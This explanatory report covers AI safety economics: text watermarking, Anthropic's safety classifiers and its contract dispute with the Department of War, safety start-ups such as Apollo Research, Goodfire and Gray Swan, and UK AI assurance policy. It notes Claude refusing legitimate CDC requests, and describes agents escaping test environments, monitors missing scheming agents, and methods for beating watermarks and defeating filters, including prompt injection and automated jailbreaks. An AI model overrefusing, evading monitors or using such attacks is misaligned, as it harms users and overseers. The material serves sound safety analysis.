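Suppose "large" has a probability of 0.8 and "big" has 0.2, and the key gives "large" an r of 0.4 and "big" an r of 0.9. The software compares 0.4^1.25, or about 0.32, with 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and writes "big" because its value is higher. Over many different contexts it still writes "large" 80% of the time, so a reader without the key sees nothing unusual, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r.

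A detector with the key recalculates r for every token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). If a person wrote the text, the r values are unrelated to the word choices, and each token contributes 1 on average. If the watermarked model wrote it, a token picked from two equally likely candidates contributes 1.5 on average. After 400 such choices, a human text would score about 400, give or take 20, and a watermarked one about 600, so a score near 600 is overwhelming evidence of the watermark. After 25 choices, the averages are 25 and 37.5, with a typical variation of 5 for the human text, so the detector will make mistakes. A token that the model was certain of contributes no evidence, which makes short factual answers hard to watermark.

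OpenAI built a working tool for watermarking text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and that, according to company documents, it was 99.9% accurate when ChatGPT had written enough new text. OpenAI had offered the public a different detector, which looked for signs of AI writing without using a watermark. It caught only 26% of AI-written text in OpenAI's tests, and the company withdrew it in July 2023.

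According to the same newspaper report, an OpenAI survey found that people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival did not. Teachers would gain most from the watermark, but they are mostly not the customers whose text it would expose. This is an externality of the kind described earlier, because the benefit goes to people outside the sale.

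OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to sales. In a statement that August, it said the watermark held up well against light paraphrasing, but that a user could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. Rewording removes the evidence because it changes the tokens and the context from which the detector calculates r. But a watermark that only catches people who don't try to hide their AI use would still catch many students. OpenAI also worried that watermarking could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. That concern has some merit, but it applies to any detector that works.

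Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in May 2024 with SynthID, which uses a secret key to influence which tokens the model chooses. In October 2024 its researchers reported a trial on about 20 million live Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers almost identically. Google also released the code, and in May 2025 it began giving selected testers access to a detector.

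The Gemini trial shows that a watermark need not make the writing worse. OpenAI's survey raised a different concern, that users would leave because someone could catch them. The trial provides little evidence on this, since students have little reason to avoid a watermark their teachers can't check.

Disclosure laws cover text less consistently than images. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Under the original timetable, this duty applies from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give products already on the market more time. China has required labels on AI-generated text since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature postponed from January to August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text.

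### Making a safeguard cheap enough

The maker of a safeguard can also make it easier to adopt by reducing its drawbacks. Anthropic reported that, in tests, the first version of its classifiers against the misuse of Claude reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. That version also raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that these drawbacks limited how widely the company could deploy the system.

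At a refusal rate of 0.38%, a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day would refuse 38,000 of them. The customers it turns away may be the ones with the best reasons to ask. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to arrange suitable access.

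Using a second model to monitor the first is expensive, even when the second model is small. Anthropic found that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to running costs. Its researchers also built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but increased computing by 50%.

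The saving came from using a probe to choose which exchanges the expensive classifier reads. Suppose the classifier adds 50% to the cost of each exchange it reads, and the probe sends it one exchange in a hundred. The average added cost is then 0.5%, plus the small cost of the probe. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm sends the exchange to the classifier rather than triggering a refusal.

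| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals per ten million harmless requests | 38,000 | 5,000 |

The comparison is a little rough, because Anthropic measured the new system's refusal rate during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but calculated its computing requirements for Claude Opus 4.0. Still, a change of model would not easily explain such large differences. The new system was also harder to defeat. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

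A developer that competes on price would have had a real reason to leave out classifiers that added 23.7% to its computing costs, but it would struggle to justify leaving them out over 1%. It would still need people to build probes for its own model, collect training examples and handle the alarms, so the remaining obstacle is mostly inconvenience.

### When the customer wants fewer limits

Tomei and colleagues hoped that large buyers such as the US military would use their purchasing rules to make AI suppliers more careful. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its rules to demand that Anthropic remove restrictions.

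According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for military users were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

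In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had offered to work with the department on improving them, but the department had not accepted. Anthropic also objected to surveillance because AI can build a detailed picture of anyone's life from location records, browsing histories and other data that the government may legally buy. Amodei wrote that the law had not caught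 up with this.

The department's supporters saw a supplier trying to keep a say in military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". The disputed limits could not make the software refuse an order in the middle of an operation, though a commander does have reason to worry about software that might. The limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce them by technical means. The government version included a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

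On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

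Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She set aside the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the designation made under one of the two laws. A week later Emil Michael, the department's under-secretary, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026).

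The other designation was still in force, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also open as of October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

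Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the department would not have to buy from it. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced in May 2026, lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that agreed to supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

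Anthropic risked losing far more than the $200 million agreement. In unrebutted evidence to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it said that the government's measures, if they came back into force, would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Few companies would run that risk for two contract terms they had no means of enforcing. Other suppliers that watched the dispute now know roughly how much they could lose by insisting on similar terms.

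### Do careful developers fall behind?

Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research can backfire without regulation. When researchers invent a safeguard, careful developers adopt it and slow down, which lets reckless developers that ignore it pull ahead. A developer with better models attracts more investment and can use those models to speed up its research, so a small lead grows. The developer that ends up in the lead may then be more reckless than the leader would have been without the safeguard.

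The argument depends on safeguards putting the developers that use them at a disadvantage. Human-feedback training did not, because a developer that skipped it would have had a worse product. Anthropic's first classifiers did, since with a 23.7% overhead the same hardware can serve about 19% fewer requests. With a 1% overhead, it can serve about 1% fewer, a difference that ordinary luck in research could easily make up. Developers that care only a little about safety are also more likely to adopt a safeguard with low overhead, since mild pressure from staff or customers may be enough. Research that reduces overhead therefore makes adoption more even, whereas safety research in general, according to the argument, makes it less even.

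The evidence that careful developers are falling behind is weak so far. The leading companies' models have remained close in ability, though some companies are more cautious than others. Anthropic is still competing even though, according to Amodei, it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But the argument that caution puts developers behind is mostly about a later stage, when AI does much more of the research and a lead is harder to close, so the current closeness doesn't refute it.

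Cheaper engineering also can't overcome every objection. A watermark costs very little to run and a contract clause costs nothing, but users objected to the watermark because it would expose them, and the department objected to being limited by Anthropic.

A law requiring every provider to watermark its text could help with adoption. OpenAI's survey asked users about a case in which a rival had no watermark, and under such a law most of them would have no unwatermarked service to switch to. Some could still run a downloadable model on their own computers and remove the watermarking step.

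In the defence dispute, the government was the customer, so it had little reason to impose the limits itself. But the department asked only for lawful uses. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI, or the use of fully autonomous weapons, the lawful-use clause would exclude those uses for every supplier, and a company that refused to support them would no longer lose the contract to one that agreed.

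## Start-ups that sell safety tools to companies using AI

A company that lets AI agents edit its code or send its emails can lose money when an agent makes a mistake, so it may buy a safeguard that the agent's developer didn't include. Several start-ups sell such safeguards. Some of their founders hope these sales will also fund protection against far worse failures, which most customers never think about.

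Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety company Apollo Research, defends this hope in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert at least six months.

### One product for two problems

Hobbhahn defines an "AGI safety product" as one that makes a profit and also makes AGI meaningfully safer. Its makers need a clear hypothesis about why it will still help when AI is much more capable. It should also speed up safety research or make today's most advanced agents safer to use. The hardest condition is that improving the product in response to customer feedback must also reduce the severe risks. For example, a firm could please its customers by spending years improving a filter for rude chatbot replies without learning anything about models that deceive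 their developers.

Hobbhahn thinks some products can meet this condition because what a firm learns from them will transfer in two ways. The first is from today's AI systems to later ones. He expects AGI to come from a version of current methods, in which developers train a large network on huge amounts of data and then use reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks. Much of today's safety work would then carry over. For example, a model's written reasoning may become unreadable, but an agent will probably still have to send commands and code to other software, and a monitor can check those. Hobbhahn calls his assumption about how AGI will be built "very load-bearing", and says his argument should not convince people who think AGI safety mainly needs new theory.

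The other transfer is from common problems to rare, severe ones. Many companies would pay to keep an agent from leaking their files, but few would pay to find out whether a model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn accepts that the two kinds of problem mostly don't overlap, but he sees exceptions. Sometimes both need the same method, which hasn't been developed yet, so a firm that builds a well-calibrated monitor for leaks can adapt it to look for scheming. Sometimes one solution covers both, as when access controls that stop a dishonest employee from copying a database would also restrict a misaligned model.

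The access controls are the more convincing example, because an agent without permission to open a database can't open it, whatever its motives. Monitors are less certain to transfer, because a scheming agent would try to hide what it does, while a careless one doesn't. A monitor that is excellent at catching accidents can therefore still miss sabotage.

Hobbhahn also argues against leaving these products to companies that only want profit. He thinks such companies would arrive years too late and struggle to hire people who understand the severe risks. He also expects that they would tend to wait for customers to complain, which would not help if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

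His other reason for choosing a business over a charity is that he guesses investors would provide money for computing faster than philanthropists would. He estimates that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He does not think a business suits all safety work, because theoretical research and most work on AI governance have no obvious product, and pressure to find one would do harm.

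### Is AI safety like IT security?

Hobbhahn compares the market's potential size with that of IT security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market. He says AI safety's share could be much lower if AI proves easy to align, or much higher if safety becomes the only thing holding back the use of AI.

The comparison holds only if the companies that buy AI bear much of the cost of its failures. A hacked company pays to restore its own systems and often has to answer to regulators and customers. But if an AI agent harms strangers who have no practical way to sue, the company using it has much less reason to spend on safety tools.

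Buyers would also have to pay for safety separately. A developer can build a monitor into its own agent, as Anthropic has done with "auto mode" in its coding tool Claude Code, which decides which actions can run without the user's approval. A customer who trusts that feature may see no need for another firm's monitor. The spending would also reduce extreme risk only if it went to tools that work against extreme risks too, and IT security budgets mostly go to defending against attacks that companies already know about.

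The size of the market also depends on what the percentage is applied to. In a shorter version of the essay, Hobbhahn reasons that if AI takes over much of the economy, the market for safety tools will be "some meaningful percentage of the entire economy". But IT security budgets are a share of what companies spend on IT, which is much less than the value of the work they do with it. Suppose an agent costs $2,000 a year to run and does work that used to cost $50,000 in wages. A security budget of 5–10% would be $100 to $200 if based on the agent's cost, and $2,500 to $5,000 if based on the wages. Nothing in the history of IT security suggests that companies would pay the larger amount.

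### Apollo Research: watching coding agents

Apollo began as a non-profit project and became known for testing whether AI models would deceive the people in charge of them. Grants supported this kind of research before Apollo had a product to sell. Philanthropists paid for much of it, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one grant of $2,178,700. The AI Safety Fund also gave Apollo money to build monitors for scheming, according to the *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up.

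In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It set up a separate product team and raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, but did not announce the amount. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer.

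Apollo Research's main product, Watcher, checks the actions of coding agents, programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that write and run software for a user. Apollo introduced it in February with the networking company Tailscale (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). The sales pitch focuses on everyday problems, such as agents that expose passwords or delete a project while its owner is "getting coffee" (*Watcher is now self-serve*). Watcher also gives security teams a record of what every agent did.

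According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the standard version catches 93% of serious failures and adds 3–5% to the cost of running an agent. A cheaper version catches 88% and adds 1–3%. Apollo measured the detection rates on 1,965 actions, which it made by inserting failures into records of real coding sessions. Apollo was testing its own product, and planted failures may be easier to spot than those of an agent trying to avoid detection.

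Much of the added cost goes to other companies for the use of their models. Watcher's standard version uses one OpenAI model to pick out suspicious actions and an Anthropic model to judge them. A customer could therefore spend a sizable share of its AI budget on safety while the start-up that designed the safeguard received little of that money.

Apollo acknowledges that buyers find it hard to judge what prevention is worth. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on coding agents, and monitoring adds 4%, or $40,000. If a serious incident would cost $500,000 and the monitor would stop 93% of them, monitoring pays for itself only when the yearly chance of an incident is above about 8.6%. Few companies know that chance for their own agents, so whether a manager buys will depend on whether they guess, say, 2% or 20%.

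Apollo offers Watcher free to individual users and invites companies to discuss an enterprise version. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* reports that "many organizations" have deployed it, but does not name them or give revenue figures. Use of a free product doesn't show that anyone will pay for it, though it may give Apollo useful data on how agents fail.

Watcher shows some sign of the transfer that Hobbhahn hopes for. It looks for leaks and deletions, but also for agents that switch off logging or tamper with the monitor itself, so customers who buy it to protect their code also get a check for behaviour that worries safety researchers. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising AGI safety product, but he writes that its transfer to severe risks and the breadth of demand have not been verified in practice.

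### Goodfire: reading and changing a model's internals

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how a neural network turns its inputs into outputs. It uses this research to find out why a model behaves as it does and to change that behaviour. Probes are one interpretability tool.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two uses for the company's methods. Companies that train or adapt models can find and correct faults, and Goodfire reports that its methods halved how often one language model made things up. Scientists can also study what a model has learned from data. By examining a model from the biology company Prima Mente, Goodfire identified a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation.

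These buyers mostly want better models or new science. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* promotes the company's software platform, Silico, as a way to debug models, improve their predictions and train them with less data. Goodfire's stated mission is to make AI models aligned, transparent and reliable, but a hospital can find Silico useful without caring about alignment.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Silico costs companies $1,000 per user per month, and projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily reach seven figures. Goodfire also plans discounts and grants for safety researchers, so its commercial customers may help pay for research that has no buyer.

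Investors have put far more into Goodfire than its published prices alone would explain. It raised $7 million in its first round and $50 million in its second, which included money from Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A thousand Silico users would bring in $12 million a year, about 1% of that valuation. Goodfire has not published its revenue, so the investment is evidence only of what investors expect customers to pay.

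Goodfire still does research relevant to severe risks. In June 2026 it published work on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, which matters because a model could behave well only during tests. But customers seem likely to spend more on uses that improve a model's performance. If interpretability makes models more capable as well as easier to inspect, its commercial success could speed up progress on both.

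### Gray Swan: selling attacks

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 its co-founders Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson helped show that adding odd-looking, automatically generated strings of text to a harmful request could make many chatbots comply. The company now sells automated attacks for finding such weaknesses and a filter meant to block such attacks. It also runs public contests with prizes for breaking AI systems.

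Gray Swan's customers fall into two groups. Developers want to find weaknesses before they release a model. Anthropic, for example, used a Gray Swan test when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Companies that deploy AI mainly want to stop strangers from manipulating their chatbots and agents. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them and send the attacker private files.

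Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. But an attacker can keep trying, and most of the agents broke a rule within 10 to 100 attempts.

This work fits Hobbhahn's argument fairly well, because the tester is always trying to outwit the system. The methods that trick a shopping agent into giving a false refund can also test whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons work. But finding a weakness doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. Gray Swan's revenue is not public. It has close ties to OpenAI, a possible customer, because Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and later became chair of its safety committee.

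### When a larger company buys the start-up

Large security firms have bought many start-ups in this field. The table lists some of the purchases announced between 2024 and 2026.

| Buyer | Start-up | Announced | What the start-up sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Automated tests and filters for AI models |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Scans of AI models and software for weaknesses |
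| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | Controls on how employees use AI tools |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | Testing and filters for AI applications |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Protection against prompt injection |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Software for testing AI applications |

F5 reported a price of $180 million for CalypsoAI. Prices like that show founders and investors that a safety-related product can pay off even if the start-up never becomes a large business. The acquirers get a product to offer their existing customers. A bank that already uses Palo Alto Networks' security tools, for example, can add protection for its AI without assessing an unfamiliar supplier.

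Some of Robust Intelligence's research continued at Cisco. Before the sale, the start-up's researchers had helped devise a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until another complies. In January 2025, members of the same team at Cisco tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with 50 harmful prompts and reported that it blocked none. Cisco also put a co-founder of the start-up in charge of a new AI research group, which released a language model for security work that April.

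At the time of purchase, Check Point said it would build a research centre around Lakera, and OpenAI said Promptfoo's free software would remain open source. Either buyer could change its plans later. These start-ups mostly studied security problems that their new owners already sold products to solve, so their research could survive for ordinary commercial reasons. Its survival would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen to work on scheming after a similar purchase.

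The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, talked to Goodfire several times over the summer, when staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire and Apollo have also agreed to assess OpenAI's work from inside the company.

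If OpenAI bought Goodfire, Goodfire's researchers might gain access to models and computing that no outside firm could afford. But other developers would have good reason to stop showing the internals of their models to a competitor's subsidiary. The purchase could therefore improve safety at OpenAI while leaving other developers with one fewer supplier.

OpenAI also plans to grow in security. In October it was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes weaknesses in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

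### What buyers say they want

There is little independent evidence on how companies weigh safety when they choose an AI supplier. Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies in 2024 and found that 46% of those changing models gave security and safety as a reason, followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and Goodfire, so it gains if customers value safety. The answer also combines security with safety, so a manager who wants to keep company data private might choose it without considering how the model behaves.

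Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has less of a stake in the answer. In its 2025 survey, 87% of respondents worried about the accuracy of AI agents and 81% about the security and privacy of data. Respondents also ranked security or privacy concerns as the most likely reason to reject a technology, ahead of high prices. This suggests that a known security problem can lose a supplier sales, but programmers often don't control the budget, and they can say that security matters without having to spend anything on it.

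Start-ups have used weaker evidence in their sales pitches. When Goodfire raised its first funding, it cited a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence from AI. McKinsey's question covered many kinds of problems, including ones with intellectual property, and a company that had such problems may have responded by using less AI. Apollo cites a finding by Snyk, which sells tools for securing code, that 80% of developers bypass their employer's rules on AI code security. If that is roughly right, a company can buy a safeguard and still get little protection from it.

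All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, when agents escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations. Apollo now cites those incidents to argue that companies need Watcher, and it reports growing interest from customers. But Apollo is selling the product, and customer interest doesn't show that spending has increased. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are better evidence, because OpenAI was considering a very large payment soon after suffering breaches. However, OpenAI was dealing with failures of its own agents, and an ordinary company that only read about them might do nothing. There is little public evidence yet on whether such companies raised their budgets.

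### Will the business change the mission?

Hobbhahn worries most that a safety company will get "pulled sideways" towards whatever earns more. It might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then discover that they pay more for tests of general ability or environments for training models. Or it might find too few developers to support a business and move to ordinary companies whose problems have little to do with extreme risk. Each step is easy to defend because more revenue could pay for more safety research later. Hobbhahn admits that he worries about such motivated reasoning in his own case.

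Some people who responded to his essay worry less about this. One argued that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, and that founders who insist on a perfect safety product may never find customers. On this view, founders should sell something useful first, then build the safety product with more money and a larger team. That could work, but for several years it would be hard to tell a firm following this plan from one that had abandoned its mission. Funders would want to know in advance what the company will build with the money, and by when.

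Apollo has tried to protect its purpose through its board. One of its three directors holds a "mission seat", which is independent of the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to hold it. If the board grows to six, it will have two mission seats, but the other directors could still outvote their holders in an ordinary vote. Becoming a public benefit corporation may not constrain the company much either. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up with that legal form, replied to Hobbhahn that no investor seemed to care about it when the company raised its first money.

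Investors can share a founder's aims and still want a return. Geoff Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund, which has invested in Apollo and in the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that safety cannot grow through philanthropy or regulation alone, and that investors who back safety companies are "chasing returns". But he concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned AI, and he wants public investment and international cooperation to address those.

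Even a company that sticks to its purpose could make AI development more profitable. A reader who was considering building monitors raised this concern in the discussion of *The case for AGI safety products*, fearing that monitors would mainly make AI more reliable for business. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors would probably help companies use AI, but were unlikely to speed up the most advanced research, where hundreds of people already work full-time. He judged the risk low and the benefit high.

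His reply addresses the speed of research better than the amount of AI in use. If a monitor prevents 80% of the harm from each task, but a company that trusts it gives its agents ten times as many tasks, total harm doubles (10 × 0.2 = 2). With only three times as many tasks, total harm would fall. Sellers have an incentive to encourage the larger increase, since customers who run more agents need more monitoring.

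Another danger is that a product seems protective but isn't. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally seemed to stop nearly all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. One of the filters they defeated came from Protect AI, the start-up that Palo Alto Networks bought. Such a filter may still stop clumsy attackers, but a company could end up less safe if buying one leads it to give its agent more access.

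Founders can answer this by letting skilled outsiders attack their products and publishing the results. Apollo has attacked Anthropic's auto mode in this way and plans similar tests with other developers. Customers would learn more about Apollo's own product, Watcher, if someone with no stake in Apollo attacked it too.

Hobbhahn also wants founders to find out whether they have a safety product before they commit to selling one. He suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration. If the research suits a business, the money becomes a stake in a new company. Otherwise, it becomes a donation to a non-profit.

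## Britain's attempt to measure and grow a market for AI assurance

The British government paid for an estimate of the size of the UK's AI assurance market. Investors in safety start-ups have otherwise had to guess how much companies will spend on checking AI. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK and estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy. DSIT also listed barriers to the market's growth, and in September 2025 it published a plan to expand the market.

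### What the £1.01 billion includes

DSIT hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the suppliers' gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. Other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviewed 30 senior ones at length and ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

The definition of assurance is broad enough to include advice, training and help with setting up procedures, as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems. A consultant who drafts a bank's AI policy and an engineer who tests the bank's chatbot both count.

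Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance, and they contribute £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the £1.01 billion total. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. Some of the total may therefore come from companies checking their own systems. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the plan for growth, says outside assessors are a relatively small part of the market. It also gives a count of more than 524 companies in the foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction, without reconciling the two.

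DSIT does not estimate how much of the money goes to severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, but its other findings suggest the share is small. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and most buyers want to protect their reputations. In the survey, 98% of business leaders were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but a count of companies excludes it because it is part of the government.

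The forecasts are less reliable than the count. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* assumes that the market will keep growing about as fast as it did in the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remain. At that rate, about 18% a year, it would reach £6.53 billion by 2035. The roadmap gives a much larger figure for 2035, £18.8 billion, but does not show how DSIT arrived at it. Reaching that figure would take about 30% growth a year for eleven years. It also depends on removing barriers to the use of AI in general, so much of the extra growth could come from companies using more AI, without being willing to pay more for checks on each system.

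Even people close to the policy have confused the two forecasts. When the government launched part of the plan in June 2026, Sue Daley of techUK, a technology trade association, said the market could grow sixfold if the country addressed the barriers, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. But Frontier expected sixfold growth with many of the barriers still in place.

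### Why companies don't buy more

Frontier estimated that customers might be willing to spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than suppliers were taking in. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so a new firm can infer little from it about how many customers to expect. Frontier attributes the gap to information asymmetry, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and a failure to coordinate. The externalities arise because a company that has its AI checked also protects outsiders and makes people more willing to trust other companies' AI, but isn't paid for either benefit. Coordination fails if, for example, buyers wait for a recognised standard while suppliers wait for buyers before they invest in meeting one.

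Many companies also don't know what they need. In DSIT's survey, only 44% of business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing British rules. About 43% reported a limited understanding of both British and foreign approaches to regulation. Some customers sought assurance because of foreign laws, notably the European Union's AI Act.

A company that buys assurance to protect its reputation will concentrate on failures the public would notice. The focus groups suggest that consumers will put little pressure on it to address others. Participants worried about a limited range of harms, and they judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark. DSIT concluded that consumers' purchases do not show companies which risks matter most.

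Demand was strongest where checking was already routine. Makers of self-driving vehicles knew about assurance because they were used to safety tests, and banks could add AI to their existing risk management. Bankers often preferred to call the work risk management or governance, so a survey about "AI assurance" may miss some of their work. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists confusion about what suppliers offer, cultural barriers, a lack of funding and slow procurement as obstacles in the defence market.

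### Why sellers struggle to prove their worth

A company that does want an assessment has trouble telling a good assessor from a bad one. DSIT cites a review by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm. Outside assessors are supposed to tell buyers which AI systems are good, but Akerlof's problem of hidden quality applies to the assessors too.

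Certificates for assessors existed in 2025, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers' competence. Technical standards were unfinished, so assessors did not know exactly what to measure a system against. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a study of whether assurance should become a profession, described the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc.

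Skilled staff are scarce because assurance requires knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and the client's industry. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms were training their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

Assessors also depend on the client for information, which may include training data, the model's parameters, or records of who approved a change. Clients fear losing trade secrets, and they may share too much if there are no agreed rules on what an assessor needs. Some have not kept their records in a usable form. Developers don't have this difficulty with their own models, which may help explain why they supply so much of the assurance. But people in the focus groups said they would not trust checks that came only from a developer with a profit to make.

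### Certifying people before methods or firms

DSIT had promised its roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it on 3 September 2025. The roadmap considers three ways to show buyers that an assessor is good:

- **Professionalisation:** individuals earn a certificate through training, or join a register after a professional body has judged their skills and experience.
- **Process certification:** a certifier approves a particular method, such as the way a firm checks a recruitment system for bias.
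- **Accreditation:** UKAS confirms that an assurance firm is competent, impartial and consistent.

The government chose to start with the people who do assurance rather than with their processes or firms. It thought the market was too young for process certification, because best practice was still changing and certificates might give a false impression of agreement. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and certification is slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. Accrediting firms was difficult because few standards existed to assess them against. UKAS was running a pilot for organisations that certify companies' management of AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but that covered only a small part of the field.

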